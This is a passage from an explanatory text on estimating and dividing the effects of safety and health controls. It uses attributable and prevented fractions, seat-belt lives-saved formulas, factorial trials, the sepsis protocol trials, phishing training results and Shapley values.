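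Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that the fraction has to be tied to a specific intervention. Writing after a dispute over how many deaths to attribute to obesity, she thinks that better data and statistical models cannot make up for failing to say what would reduce the risk. This seems right, because a diet, a drug and an operation could produce the same weight loss but affect mortality differently. In the same way, replacing the old machines might prevent all 8 extra injuries, while a warning sign might prevent only one. The 44% is therefore best treated as the largest share of injuries that a control could prevent by removing the extra risk from old machines. The evaluator still has to multiply it by coverage and by the fraction of that extra risk that the control removes.

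A factor can also help cause a case that would have happened without it, as with the two fires. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* distinguishes the excess fraction, which researchers estimate, from the etiologic fraction, which can be larger because it covers every case in which the exposure played a causal part. Nobody can observe the etiologic fraction directly, but an evaluator deciding whether to remove the exposure needs only the excess fraction.

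### Fractions for a protective measure

For a control that lowers risk, the equivalent of Levin's formula is the prevented fraction, meaning the part of the harm expected without the control that the control has already prevented:

prevented fraction = p(1 − RR)

Now p is the proportion of the population that the control covers, and RR is the risk with the control divided by the risk without it. Since 1 − RR is the control's efficacy, the formula is coverage times efficacy. It assumes that covered and uncovered people would face the same risk without the control.

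The preventable fraction is the part of the remaining harm that the control would prevent if it covered everyone. *Estimation of the Impact of Meningococcal Serogroup C Universal Vaccination in Italy* gives it as (Ip − Iv) ÷ Ip, where Ip is the incidence of disease in the whole population and Iv is the incidence among vaccinated people. In the symbols used above, this is:

preventable fraction = (1 − p)(1 − RR) ÷ (1 − p(1 − RR))

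On route A, p is 0.5 and RR is 0.2. X has prevented 40% of the 300 incidents, or 120, which leaves 180. Extending X to the rest of the route would prevent 67% of those 180, or another 120. The two percentages have similar names, so a reader could mistake the 67% for what X has achieved so far.

The second figure also assumes that X would work as well on the uncovered half of route A as on the covered half. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* shows that the preventable fraction depends on the protection's effect among people who don't yet have it, and that this effect can vary between groups. If the firm put X in the easiest places first, 120 is too optimistic.

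### Inferring saved lives from deaths

Police can record the deaths of people wearing seat belts much more easily than the lives that belts save, because nobody can tell which survivors would have died without one. *Lives Saved Calculations for Seat Belts and Frontal Air Bags* (Glassbrenner and Starnes, 2009) describes how NHTSA instead estimates the number of lives saved from the number of deaths.

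NHTSA estimates that lap and shoulder belts, when people use them, reduce the risk of death by 45% for front-seat car occupants and by 60% for those in light trucks, a category that includes SUVs and vans. Suppose 10,000 front-seat car occupants die while wearing belts. They are the 55% whom belts failed to save, so 10,000 ÷ 0.55 = 18,182 belted people were in crashes that would have killed them unbelted. Belts saved the other 8,182. In general, with E for effectiveness and F for the number of belted deaths:

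lives saved = E × F ÷ (1 − E)

NHTSA's *Lives Saved FAQs* (2009) applies the formula to deaths in 2007, when 760 drivers died wearing three-point belts in cars without frontal air bags. At 48% effectiveness, the formula gives 702 lives saved. The agency repeats the calculation for each combination of vehicle, seat and belt type, then adds up the results. It calculates them separately because effectiveness ranged from 19% for a lap belt in the front middle seat of a car to 73% for a lap and shoulder belt in an outer rear seat of a light truck.

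The estimate of lives saved is sensitive to E. With 10,000 belted deaths, an effectiveness of 40% gives 6,667 lives saved, and 50% gives 10,000. An agency also cannot use the formula to detect a fall in belt effectiveness. Suppose effectiveness fell from 45% to 40% among the same 18,182 people. Belts would then save 7,273 of them and 10,909 would die. An agency that still used 45% would put those 10,909 deaths into the formula and report 8,926 lives saved, up from 8,182. E therefore has to be estimated separately, which NHTSA's researchers do by comparing belted and unbelted occupants in similar fatal crashes.

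Similarly, a rise in lives saved does not necessarily mean that a control has improved. Kahane, who evaluated vehicle safety technologies for NHTSA, reports that the effectiveness of seat belts has stayed quite stable, while the number of lives a technology saves each year changes with how many vehicles have it and how far they travel. *Maternal influenza vaccine strategies in Kenya* gives both the number of cases averted and the prevented fraction, because a bad influenza year raises the first even when coverage and effectiveness are unchanged.

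The latest figure for belt use in the United States, from NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), is 91.3% of adults in front seats during daylight, almost the same as the 91.2% in 2024. For lives saved, the report still cites an estimate for 2017 of about 14,955 people aged five and over.

NHTSA estimated that seat belts saved 15,147 lives in 2007 and would have saved another 5,024 if everyone had worn one. A campaign to increase belt use could therefore have saved at most 5,024 more lives that year. Saving more would have required better belts or a different control.

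### Where the inputs go wrong

Efficacy figures often come from ideal conditions. If the 80% for X comes from a supplier's trial with trained operators, and ordinary staff achieve 60%, X prevents 90 incidents instead of 120. NHTSA avoids this problem by rating belts as people wear them, including with the shoulder strap behind the back. Glassbrenner and Starnes note that the ratings would be higher if everyone wore belts properly. Efficacy can also change after it is measured. *Estimating All-Cause Deaths Averted in the First Two Years*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination in Italy, treats vaccine effectiveness as varying with the number of doses, the time since the last dose and the variant in circulation. A single figure from soon after vaccination would have overstated the protection later.

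Another common error is to count coverage twice. Suppose a study compares route A as a whole before and after the firm applied X to half of it, and finds a 40% reduction. That 40% already reflects the 50% coverage. An evaluator who mistakes it for X's efficacy and multiplies by coverage again will conclude that X prevents 60 incidents, half the true number.

The opposite mistake, leaving coverage out, is easy to make with the seat-belt formula, which takes only belted deaths. In the 2007 example, another 783 drivers died without using the belts available to them, and belts saved none of these drivers. Putting all 1,543 deaths into the formula would give 1,424 lives saved, about double the right answer. For use with all deaths, Glassbrenner and Starnes give a version that includes coverage:

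lives saved = E × u × F ÷ (1 − E × u)

Here F is all deaths, and u is the proportion of belt users among the people who would have died without belts. For these drivers u is about 65%, which again gives 702 lives saved. *Impact of Influenza Vaccination on the Burden of Severe Influenza* uses the same formula, with vaccination coverage in place of u, to estimate how many hospital admissions vaccination prevented among older people in Spain.

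Using the 91% from roadside surveys for u would be wrong, because belt users and non-users differ in risk. In 2024, 91.2% of adults in front seats wore belts in the daytime. If the other 8.8% had been no more likely than belt users to be in a potentially fatal crash, they would have made up between 15% and 19% of daytime front-seat deaths, depending on whether belts prevent 45% or 60% of deaths. They made up 39.7%, so unbelted people were roughly three to four times as likely as belted people to be in a crash that would kill an unbelted person. This may be partly because people who don't buckle up also drive less carefully.

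This difference in risk greatly inflates simple estimates of how well seat belts work. Dividing each group's share of the 2024 deaths by its share of the people on the road suggests that belts cut the risk of death by about 85%. Much of this apparent benefit comes from differences between people who wear belts and people who don't, so NHTSA compares people in similar crashes.

Coverage is affected too, because what matters is the fraction of the risk that a control covers, and this can be much smaller than the fraction of people or places. NHTSA therefore uses a model to convert observed daytime belt use, X, into use among people in potentially fatal crashes:

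use in potentially fatal crashes = 0.47249X² + 0.43751X

The model converts an observed 91.3% to about 79%. It dates from 2003, so the figure is only rough for 2025. NHTSA no longer depends on such a conversion to count lives saved. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the agency switched in 2002 from survey data to police reports of whether each person killed was wearing a belt.

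The firm could make the same mistake with control X. Suppose it has installed X at half its sites, but these are safer sites that produce only 20% of the incidents on route A. Coverage is then 0.20 rather than 0.50, and X prevents 48 incidents a year instead of 120. If X works as well at the remaining sites, extending it to them would prevent another 192 incidents a year, rather than the 120 implied by a coverage of 0.50.

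## Measuring the effect of one control within a package

The ceiling calculations took the 80% efficacy of X as given, but that figure is difficult to measure when X runs alongside other controls. If the firm introduces X, a training course and better lighting in the same month, and incidents fall by 200, X may have prevented all 200 or none. Randomisation alone doesn't solve this. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* notes that a randomised trial is an excellent way to evaluate a whole package, but was never intended to provide information about its components. To measure the effect of X, an evaluator has to compare groups that differ only in whether they have X.

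### Adding, removing and staggering a control

An evaluator can add X to existing practice at a random half of the firm's sites. The difference in outcomes between the two halves estimates what X adds to the controls already there, which is what the firm needs to know before buying it. The evaluator should record what existing practice includes, because the result depends on it. If a third of the comparison sites already use something equivalent to X, the measured difference will be about a third smaller than the effect of X at sites that have no equivalent.

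A firm that already has X can measure its effect by removing it from a random half of its sites. In theory, this gives the same result as adding X to the same set of other controls, but the two results can differ because some effects outlast the control. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) cites studies in which security quiz scores rose after training and fell back to their old level within four to five months. A firm that cancelled such a course and measured the result two months later could easily conclude that the course had never had any effect. Measuring too soon after adding a control can also understate its effect, because staff may need months to learn to use it.

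If the firm intends to put X everywhere, it can still estimate X's effect by randomizing the order in which sites receive it. Suppose two groups of sites each have 100 incidents in the first quarter, and incidents are falling by 10 a quarter everywhere for unrelated reasons. The first group gets X at the start of the second quarter and records 75 incidents that quarter, while the second group, still without X, records 90. A before-and-after comparison in the first group would attribute the whole drop of 25 incidents to X. Comparing the two groups in the second quarter gives the correct figure, 15. This comparison is possible only until the second group gets X, so it will underestimate the effect of a control that takes a long time to work.

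### Testing two controls at once

A factorial trial varies several controls independently. Suppose the firm wants to test control Y, which prevents 150 of the 500 incidents on route B, and control V, a refresher course for the staff who work there. It randomly assigns a quarter of its sites to each combination. The table shows how many incidents the firm would have on route B each year if it used each combination at all its sites.

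| | Without V | With V |
|---|---|---|
| Without Y | 500 | 400 |
| With Y | 350 | 320 |

V prevents 100 incidents at sites without Y and 30 at sites with it. The average of the two, 65, is called the main effect of V, and their difference, 70, is the interaction. A firm that has Y and plans to keep it should expect V to prevent 30 incidents. If it used the main effect, it would expect more than twice that number.

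Whether two controls interact can depend on whether the evaluator measures their effects as percentages or as numbers of incidents. Y alone cuts incidents by 30% and V alone by 20%. If each kept its percentage when combined with the other, the firm would have 500 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 280 incidents with both. The controls would then not interact in percentage terms, but they would in numbers of incidents, because V would prevent 70 incidents with Y and 100 without it. The actual figure with both is 320, so each control reduces the other's effect on either measure.

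Two controls can also prevent more incidents together than the sum of what each prevents alone. In a factorial trial of the firm's alarm and responder, neither would prevent any incidents alone and the two together would prevent 80. Each would have a main effect of 40, but adding either one would prevent 80 incidents at a firm that already has the other and none at a firm that doesn't.

A factorial trial uses every site to estimate the main effects of both V and Y. With 400 sites, 200 have V and 200 don't, so the firm can estimate V's main effect about as precisely as if it had used all 400 to test V alone. But if sites vary to a similar degree in all four groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many sites. A trial large enough to show that V works on average may therefore be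 too small to show whether V is worth adding to Y.

Linda Collins's multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) builds this kind of trial into the design of a package. In the preparation phase, researchers set out how they think the package works, choose candidate components and pilot them. They also set an aim, which *Guidance on selecting a translational framework for intervention development* describes as a balance between effectiveness, affordability, scalability and efficiency, where an efficient package contains only active components. In the optimisation phase, they test the components, often in a factorial trial, and keep those whose effects justify their cost. In the evaluation phase, they compare the resulting package with an alternative in an ordinary randomised trial.

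The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so five components, each either present or absent, give 32. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)* explains that researchers can run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations and still estimate the effects that matter most to them. However, running only a fraction makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In the usual half-fraction of 16 combinations, the main effect of each component cannot be separated from the interaction among the other four. Researchers normally assume that this interaction is negligible, which is often reasonable but would be a bad assumption for a system whose parts work only when all of them are present.

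Researchers still need the evaluation phase after they have tested every component. They are more likely to keep components that did well partly by luck, so adding up the estimated effects of those components will tend to overstate the package's effect. Researchers have completed all three phases of MOST at least once. According to *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, researchers working on smoking cessation used factorial trials to identify active components, combined them, and found in a randomised trial that the combination did better than recommended standard care.

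### A sepsis protocol that stopped adding anything

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own tissues. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low and organs may fail. Between 1997 and 2000, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues at a hospital in Detroit tested a six-hour protocol for these patients, called early goal-directed therapy. Staff monitored arterial blood pressure, along with the pressure and oxygen level of the blood returning to the heart. They gave fluids, drugs and red blood cells until each measure reached its target.

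*Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (2001) reported the results for 263 patients, of whom 130 were randomly assigned to the protocol and 133 to standard therapy. In the protocol group 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% in the standard group. International guidelines adopted the protocol, but *Management of septic shock* points out that it remained unclear which elements had reduced mortality and whether something simpler would work as well.

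Three groups of researchers later tested the protocol in many more hospitals. *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock* (Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015) reports the English trial, ProMISe, and compares it with the American and Australasian trials, ProCESS and ARISE.

| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Deaths counted | Protocol | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit (2001) | 1 | 263 | In hospital | 30.5% | 46.5% |
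| ProCESS (2014) | 31 | 1,341 | In hospital, by day 60 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE (2014) | 51 | 1,600 | By day 90 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe (2015) | 56 | 1,260 | By day 90 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

A third group in ProCESS followed a simpler protocol that didn't require the central catheter, the transfusions or the drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. In that group, 18.2% of patients died, so the trial provided no evidence that these components saved lives.

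None of the three trials alone could rule out a modest benefit. Fewer patients died than the researchers had planned for, and Mouncey and colleagues calculate that both ProCESS and ARISE were still compatible with a 20% relative reduction in mortality. NIHR Evidence's *An emergency department protocol to restore circulation doesn't improve outcomes* summarises a pooled analysis of 3,723 patients from the three trials, in which 24.9% died with the protocol and 25.4% with usual care. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.82 to 1.14, corresponds to a range from about four fewer deaths per 100 patients to about three more. This excludes, for these hospitals, a benefit as large as the 16 fewer deaths per 100 seen in Detroit.

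The most natural explanation is that usual care had improved. Before randomisation in ProMISe, every patient had received antibiotics and the typical patient had received about two litres of fluid. Half of the usual-care group then received a central catheter anyway, though almost never the kind that monitors oxygen continuously. *Early goal-directed therapy in severe sepsis and septic shock* (Nguyen, Jaehne and colleagues, 2016) adds up the fluid patients received from arrival at hospital to the end of the six hours. In Detroit, the protocol group got 1,482 ml more than the control group. In the later trials the gap was 175 to 697 ml, mostly because usual-care patients got more fluid than the Detroit control group had.

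So the trials may all be right, because they measured different things. The Detroit researchers estimated what the protocol added to the care of the late 1990s, and the later researchers estimated what it added to care that may already have included its useful parts. Suppose, for illustration, that early fluids accounted for 14 of the 16 deaths avoided per 100 patients and the rest of the protocol for two. Once every hospital gives early fluids, a trial of the protocol can find at most two deaths avoided per 100 patients, even though fluids save as many lives as before. Reading that trial as evidence that hospitals can stop giving early fluids would be a serious mistake.

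If this is the whole explanation, the protocol should still help in hospitals where usual care lags behind. But NIHR Evidence reports that the protocol was no more effective in hospitals with less intensive usual care, and Mouncey and colleagues found no sign that its effect depended on how far usual care followed a protocol. These findings count against the explanation, but not decisively, because the comparisons are tests of interaction, which need very large samples, and perhaps none of the hospitals resembled Detroit in 1997.

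Nguyen and colleagues, who include Rivers and so have a stake, argue for one of several rival explanations, that the Detroit patients were sicker. The Detroit patients' blood returned to the heart with an oxygen saturation of about 49%, compared with 70% or more in the later trials. *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* warns that these readings are hard to compare, because the later researchers took theirs after randomisation, when treatment had begun. The pooled analysis also found no benefit for patients with more severe shock.

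The Detroit result may also have exaggerated a smaller effect. According to The Bottom Line's *Rivers*, the researchers chose a sample size of 260 to detect a fall of 15 percentage points. With so few patients, only a difference of about 12 points or more could have reached statistical significance. If the true benefit had been five points, any statistically significant benefit the trial found would have been at least twice the true size.

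How the Detroit team delivered the protocol may also have mattered. *Conservative fluid therapy in septic shock* mentions that patients in the protocol group had a dedicated investigator to ensure compliance. An extra person at the bedside for six hours might help a patient whatever targets that person is pursuing.

Nobody can rerun the Detroit trial with the usual care of 1997, so these explanations will probably never be fully separated. Better usual care and an exaggerated first result both seem likely to have played a part.

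Adding the protocol to other kinds of care can be harmful. *The Early Recognition and Management of Sepsis in Sub-Saharan African Adults* pools two randomised trials of early goal-directed care and finds that mortality was 26% higher with the intervention (confidence interval 0% to 58%). In one of the trials, 65 of the 106 patients in the intervention group developed breathing problems that forced staff to stop the fluids. An average over all settings is therefore of limited use. *Early outcome of early-goal directed therapy for patients with sepsis* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) combines 17 trials and finds an 11% relative reduction in mortality, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant and results varied widely between trials. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the protocol would learn more from the trials whose usual care was closest to its own.

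### Phishing training: a weak effect or low engagement

Attackers send phishing emails to trick people into clicking a link, often to steal a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho and colleagues studied this practice at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation, using data on 19,789 employees over eight monthly campaigns in 2023.

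Employees were randomly assigned to one of five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page. The other four groups each got a different version of the training, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either generic or tailored to the email that had fooled the employee.

The control group mattered because some emails drew far more clicks than others. In the study, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August would see clicks fall sharply even without training.

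Trained employees' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Averaging the ten emails equally, about 13.8% of the control group and about 12.0% of the trained groups clicked. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training, with a confidence interval from 5% to 14%. The effect is real but small. The format made almost no difference, with averages between 11.9% and 12.2% for all four kinds of training.

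A small effect like this could mean that the lesson is poor, or that few people take it. Suppose a lesson prevents 40% of clicks among people who complete it, but only 24% of people do. If completers are otherwise typical, clicks fall by 0.24 × 0.40, or 9.6%. A lesson that everyone completes and that prevents 9.6% of clicks would have the same effect. In the terms used for control X, the first lesson has low coverage, so an employer using it should work on getting more people to finish it. The second has low efficacy, so an employer using it should look for a better lesson.

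Employees at UC San Diego Health completed only 24% of training sessions, and more than half of sessions ended within 10 seconds. But people who close the page at once still learn that they have been fooled, which may be enough to make them more careful. Dividing the 9.5% by 0.24 therefore does not show that the lesson prevents 40% of clicks among those who complete it.

Comparing people who finish training with people who don't is no better, because they may differ in other ways. Among employees who received interactive training, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking later. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these employees may be more careful people. As evidence that the training helped, they note that employees who completed the static lesson did no better than those who didn't, whereas careful people should do better in both groups. This is suggestive, but employees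 had to answer every question to finish the interactive lesson and only had to scroll to the end of a page to finish the static one, so finishing the interactive lesson may have selected for a more careful group.

A better test is to randomise something that raises completion. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lain and others suggesting that making training mandatory or offering positive incentives does not make it more effective. In the same study, trained employees did no better than employees who only received emails warning of the consequences of failing again. If that holds elsewhere, most of the benefit comes from reminding people that phishing exists, and low engagement isn't the main problem. An employer who only wants to know whether to keep the programme as it is doesn't need to answer this question, because the 1.7 points reflect how staff actually behave.

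### When there are too few incidents to count

Ho and colleagues had thousands of clicks to analyse because their study covered almost 20,000 employees and the failure rate was above 10%. Most organisations have far fewer incidents of the kind they care about, so collecting enough to analyse may take too long.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and their standard deviation is the square root of their average. The standard deviation is about 32 for a firm that averages 1,000 incidents a year and about three for a firm that averages 10. Control X prevents 12% of all incidents. For the large firm that is 120 a year, well outside the ordinary variation, but for the small firm it is 1.2, which is well within it.

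To work out how long a study must last, let N be the number of incidents a year without the control and r the proportion that the control prevents. The evaluator compares equal periods with and without the control, uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Approximately:

years needed in each arm = 7.85 × (2 − r) ÷ (r² × N)

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For X at the large firm, this gives 7.85 × 1.88 ÷ (0.0144 × 1,000), or just over one year with X and the same without it. The small firm needs 102 years of each.

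| Reduction in incidents | 1,000 incidents a year | 100 a year | 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.2 years | 42 years | 423 years |
| 12% | 1.0 years | 10 years | 102 years |
| 30% | 0.15 years | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 0.05 years | 0.5 years | 4.7 years |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. This is a particular problem for partial controls, because a control that addresses only a small part of a risk can have only a small effect on the total. Real incidents also often come in clusters, which lengthens the study further. If the variance of the incident count is twice its average, the study takes twice as long as it would if the two were equal.

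The evaluator can save time by counting only the incidents that the control could affect. X reduces incidents on route A from 300 to 180, a fall of 40%, which the large firm could detect in about three months per arm if it left out the other 700 incidents, which only add noise. The firm should still track the total, because a count of route A would miss any incidents that X pushed onto routes B and C. The small firm has only three incidents a year on route A, so it would still need 26 years per arm. Its best option is to pool data with other firms, since about 26 firms of its size could together detect the effect with one year per arm.

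If the small firm still runs the trial, with one year with X and one without, it has only about a 6% chance of a statistically significant result, barely more than the 5% it would have if X did nothing. Suppose it records 10 incidents without X and nine with it. The confidence interval for X's effect runs from a fall of about 63% to more than a doubling. The result isn't significant, but reporting that "the trial found no effect" would be misleading, because the data are also compatible with X preventing half of all incidents.

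A null result is evidence of little or no contribution only when the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. The pooled sepsis trials rule out a benefit on the scale of the Detroit result, but they do not rule out preventing two deaths per 100 patients, which many doctors would consider well worth having.

### Using an intermediate outcome instead

When a harm is too rare to measure directly, evaluators often measure something that comes before it, such as near misses, clicks on fake emails or laboratory readings. These intermediate or surrogate outcomes give results sooner, but they support conclusions about the harm only if their link to it has been established separately.

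Ho and colleagues' study of phishing training measured clicks as a proxy for the stolen passwords and data breaches that UC San Diego Health wants to prevent. About 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails could mean fewer stolen passwords. But if training mainly deters curious people who would have left the fake page without typing anything, it will reduce clicks without reducing thefts. Training could also have benefits that clicks don't measure, such as making staff quicker to report suspicious emails, which the study didn't examine.

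Even if fewer clicks reliably lead to fewer breaches, the two may not fall in proportion. Suppose an attacker needs one click from anyone in the organisation, and each recipient decides independently. If the attacker sends ten emails, cutting the click rate from 13.8% to 12.0% lowers the chance of at least one click from 77% to 72%. With 100 emails, the chance is above 99.9% at either click rate, so the training would reduce clicks by about an eighth but barely change the attacker's chance of getting in.

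The evaluator needs evidence that changing the intermediate outcome changes the harm, and that the control has no important effect on the harm by another path. A correlation between the intermediate outcome and the harm is not enough. Irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death, but patients who took drugs to suppress them died more often. One demanding check is to compare people with the same intermediate result and see whether those with the control suffer as much harm as those without it. For phishing, trained and untrained employees who click would have to be equally likely to give away their passwords. Even this check can mislead, because people who click despite training may be unusual.

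The most convincing evidence that an intermediate outcome predicts harm comes from a series of trials that measured both. If controls that lowered the intermediate outcome more also lowered the harm more, an evaluator has some basis for predicting the effect of a similar control. The sepsis trials show why one trial is not enough. In Detroit, patients on the protocol had better oxygen and lactate readings, less severe organ dysfunction and fewer deaths, so these measures seemed to predict survival. In ProMISe, patients on the protocol had significantly worse organ-failure scores after six hours (6.4 against 5.6) but were no more likely to die. Mouncey and colleagues attribute the worse scores to more intensive treatment. An evaluator relying on the score would have concluded that the protocol was harming patients.

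## Dividing an effect among controls that overlap

Two controls overlap when each would have prevented some of the same harm. An evaluator who measures them separately and adds up the results counts that harm twice. An organisation therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit for a fall in accidents or disease, and different rules can give very different answers.

### Why separate effects can add up to 170%

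Hammond and colleagues (1979) compared lung cancer deaths among American insulation workers, who handled asbestos, with those among people who did not. The rates below, in deaths per 100,000 person-years, come from *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates*, a Virginia Commonwealth University teaching page.

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos | 58 | 602 |

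If these differences are causal, the workers who smoked would have had a rate of 58 instead of 602 if they had never smoked, a reduction of 90%. If they had smoked but never handled asbestos, their rate would have been 123, a reduction of 80%. The two reductions add up to 170%, which exceeds the maximum possible reduction of 100%.

This happens because most of the deaths depended on both causes. Smoking alone adds 112 deaths to the baseline of 11, and asbestos alone adds 47. Together they add 591, which is 432 more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing smoking prevents 112 + 432 = 544 deaths, and removing asbestos prevents 47 + 432 = 479. Adding 544 and 479 counts the 432 twice. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* does the same calculation with relative risks. It splits these workers' 53-fold risk into 1 for the baseline, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the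 interaction.

Suppose a stop-smoking programme could eliminate smoking and a ban could eliminate asbestos exposure. If the programme comes first, it prevents 544 deaths and the ban prevents another 47. If the ban comes first, it prevents 479 and the programme prevents another 112. The ban's credit is therefore 47 or 479 deaths, depending on the order, even though the two controls together prevent 591 either way.

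Separate effects can also add up to less than the total. With both controls in place, an evaluator who measured what each one added to the other would credit the programme with preventing 112 deaths and the ban with preventing 47. That leaves 432 of the 591 prevented deaths credited to neither control.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley developed in cooperative game theory, averages each control's contribution over every possible order of introduction. The stop-smoking programme gets the average of 544 and 112, which is 328. The ban gets the average of 479 and 47, which is 263. These add up to 591, so the method attributes 55% of the excess deaths to smoking and 45% to asbestos.

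For more than two controls, let v(S) be the reduction that a set of controls S achieves, or R(no controls) − R(S) in the notation used earlier. In each possible order, control i gets credit for what it adds to the controls ahead of it. Averaging these credits gives:

Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S without i of w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The weight w(S) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the controls in S come before i. If there are n controls in total and s of them are in S, w(S) equals s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!. For two controls, both weights are one half.

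At full coverage, X prevents 240 of the 300 incidents on route A. The firm could also install a control Z, which alone would prevent half of the 300, or 150. (This Z is different from the one that prevented one incident a year.) If the two work independently, Z stops half of the 60 incidents that get past X, so together they prevent 270.

| Order | Credit to X | Credit to Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
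| X first | 240 | 30 | 270 |
| Z first | 120 | 150 | 270 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 180 | 90 | 270 |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total. Symmetry requires equal shares for two controls that add the same amount to every combination of the others. The null-player axiom requires a share of zero for a control that never adds anything. Additivity requires that if the firm divides the credit at its northern and southern sites separately, each control's two shares add up to its share for the whole firm. Without the null-player axiom, the Shapley value would not be the only such rule, because splitting the credit equally among all controls, including useless ones, satisfies the other three.

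The firm can work out the shares of X and Z from the axioms without listing any orders. The joint effect has three parts: 240 incidents prevented whenever X is present, 150 whenever Z is present, and a correction of −120 for their overlap when both are present. Z is a null player in the first part, so X gets all 240, and likewise Z gets all 150 in the second. The two controls are symmetric in the correction, so each loses 60. Additivity allows the firm to sum the parts, which gives 180 for X and 90 for Z.

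Even with the rule fixed, the shares depend on the data. The meta-analysis *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pools 17 studies and finds a much smaller joint effect than Hammond and colleagues did. Relative to people with neither exposure, the odds of lung cancer were 1.70 times as high with asbestos alone, 5.65 times with smoking alone and 8.70 times with both. If we treat these as relative risks, which is reasonable for a rare disease, removing smoking cuts the risk by 80% and removing asbestos cuts it by 35%. The Shapley value then gives smoking 76% of the excess and asbestos 24%. The two estimates of the joint effect may differ partly because insulation workers had heavier exposure than others who handle asbestos.

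The same data can give different shares depending on the rule used to divide the effect. The equal-split rule of Luo and colleagues is equivalent to a Shapley value, because averaging each exposure's contribution over the two possible orders gives the same shares. They also tried other rules. Under one that assigns more responsibility to the worker's own background risk, asbestos's share is 30%. Under another that counts negligent asbestos exposure as more blameworthy than smoking, it is 56% to 57%. More data on lung cancer would not show which rule is right, because the rules differ in how they assign blame.

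### Car safety and malaria

A simpler approach is to credit controls in the order people adopted them. Take 10,000 front-seat car occupants in crashes that would kill them without a seat belt or an air bag. NHTSA estimates that belts prevent 45% of such deaths. Suppose an air bag prevents 12% of whatever deaths would occur without it.

Of 10,000 people who would die without either control, belts get credit for saving 4,500 because cars had them before air bags. Air bags then get credit for 12% of the remaining 5,500, or 660. In the opposite order, air bags would get 1,200 and belts 3,960. The Shapley values average the two orders, which gives belts 4,230 and air bags 930. The total is 5,160 in each case.

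Historical order suits a regulator who is deciding whether to require air bags in cars whose occupants already wear belts, because it credits air bags with the 660 lives they would add to those saved by belts. But once the cars have air bags, the figure of 4,500 for belts is out of date, because 3,960 more of these people would die if they stopped wearing belts. The firm could make a similar mistake with X, which prevented 240 incidents when it was the only control on route A. Once Z is there too, dropping X would lead to 120 more incidents.

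Bhatt and colleagues (2015) estimated how many malaria cases had been prevented in sub-Saharan Africa since 2000 by insecticide-treated bed nets, artemisinin-based drugs and indoor insecticide spraying. *Global Fight against Malaria* gives the total as 663 million cases, with an uncertainty interval of 542 to 753 million, and attributes 68% of them (about 451 million) to nets, 22% (about 146 million) to drugs and 10% (about 66 million) to spraying.

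The 663 million is part of a larger fall. According to the review *Malaria*, sub-Saharan Africa had 943 million fewer cases between 2001 and 2015 than it would have had at 2000 rates, and the three controls accounted for 70% of this reduction. The shares also depend on which outcome is measured. Nets again account for 68% of the reduction in the prevalence of infection in 2015, but drugs account for 19% and spraying for 13%.

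*Global Fight against Malaria* rightly warns against using these percentages to rank the controls by effectiveness, because each control's share also depends on how widely and how early countries used it. *The economics of malaria control in an age of declining aid* reports that the studies treat nets as the most effective control, responsible for 68% of the progress. That is 6.8 times the share of spraying, but if nets protected ten times as many people for as long, spraying would have prevented about 47% more cases per person protected.

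A health ministry cannot use the 10% credited to spraying to predict what spraying would add in a district that already has nets. Some people who sleep under a net would have avoided malaria through spraying alone, so shares that add up to 100% have to assign those prevented cases to one control or divide them between the two. The ministry needs to compare the number of cases with nets alone to the number with both nets and spraying.

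### Using shares to decide what to do

Some people want to use the Shapley value to make decisions as well as to assign credit. Sempere's *Shapley values* makes this case to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. It criticizes the use of counterfactual impact, another name for marginal contribution.

In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. Because the joint project needs both of them, each could claim a counterfactual impact of 15, compared with 10 for a separate project. If each tries to maximise this figure, they will choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would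 lead them to choose the separate projects.

Sempere also gives examples where counterfactual impact seems too small, as it does for the two people who lit fires. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so neither has any counterfactual impact, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

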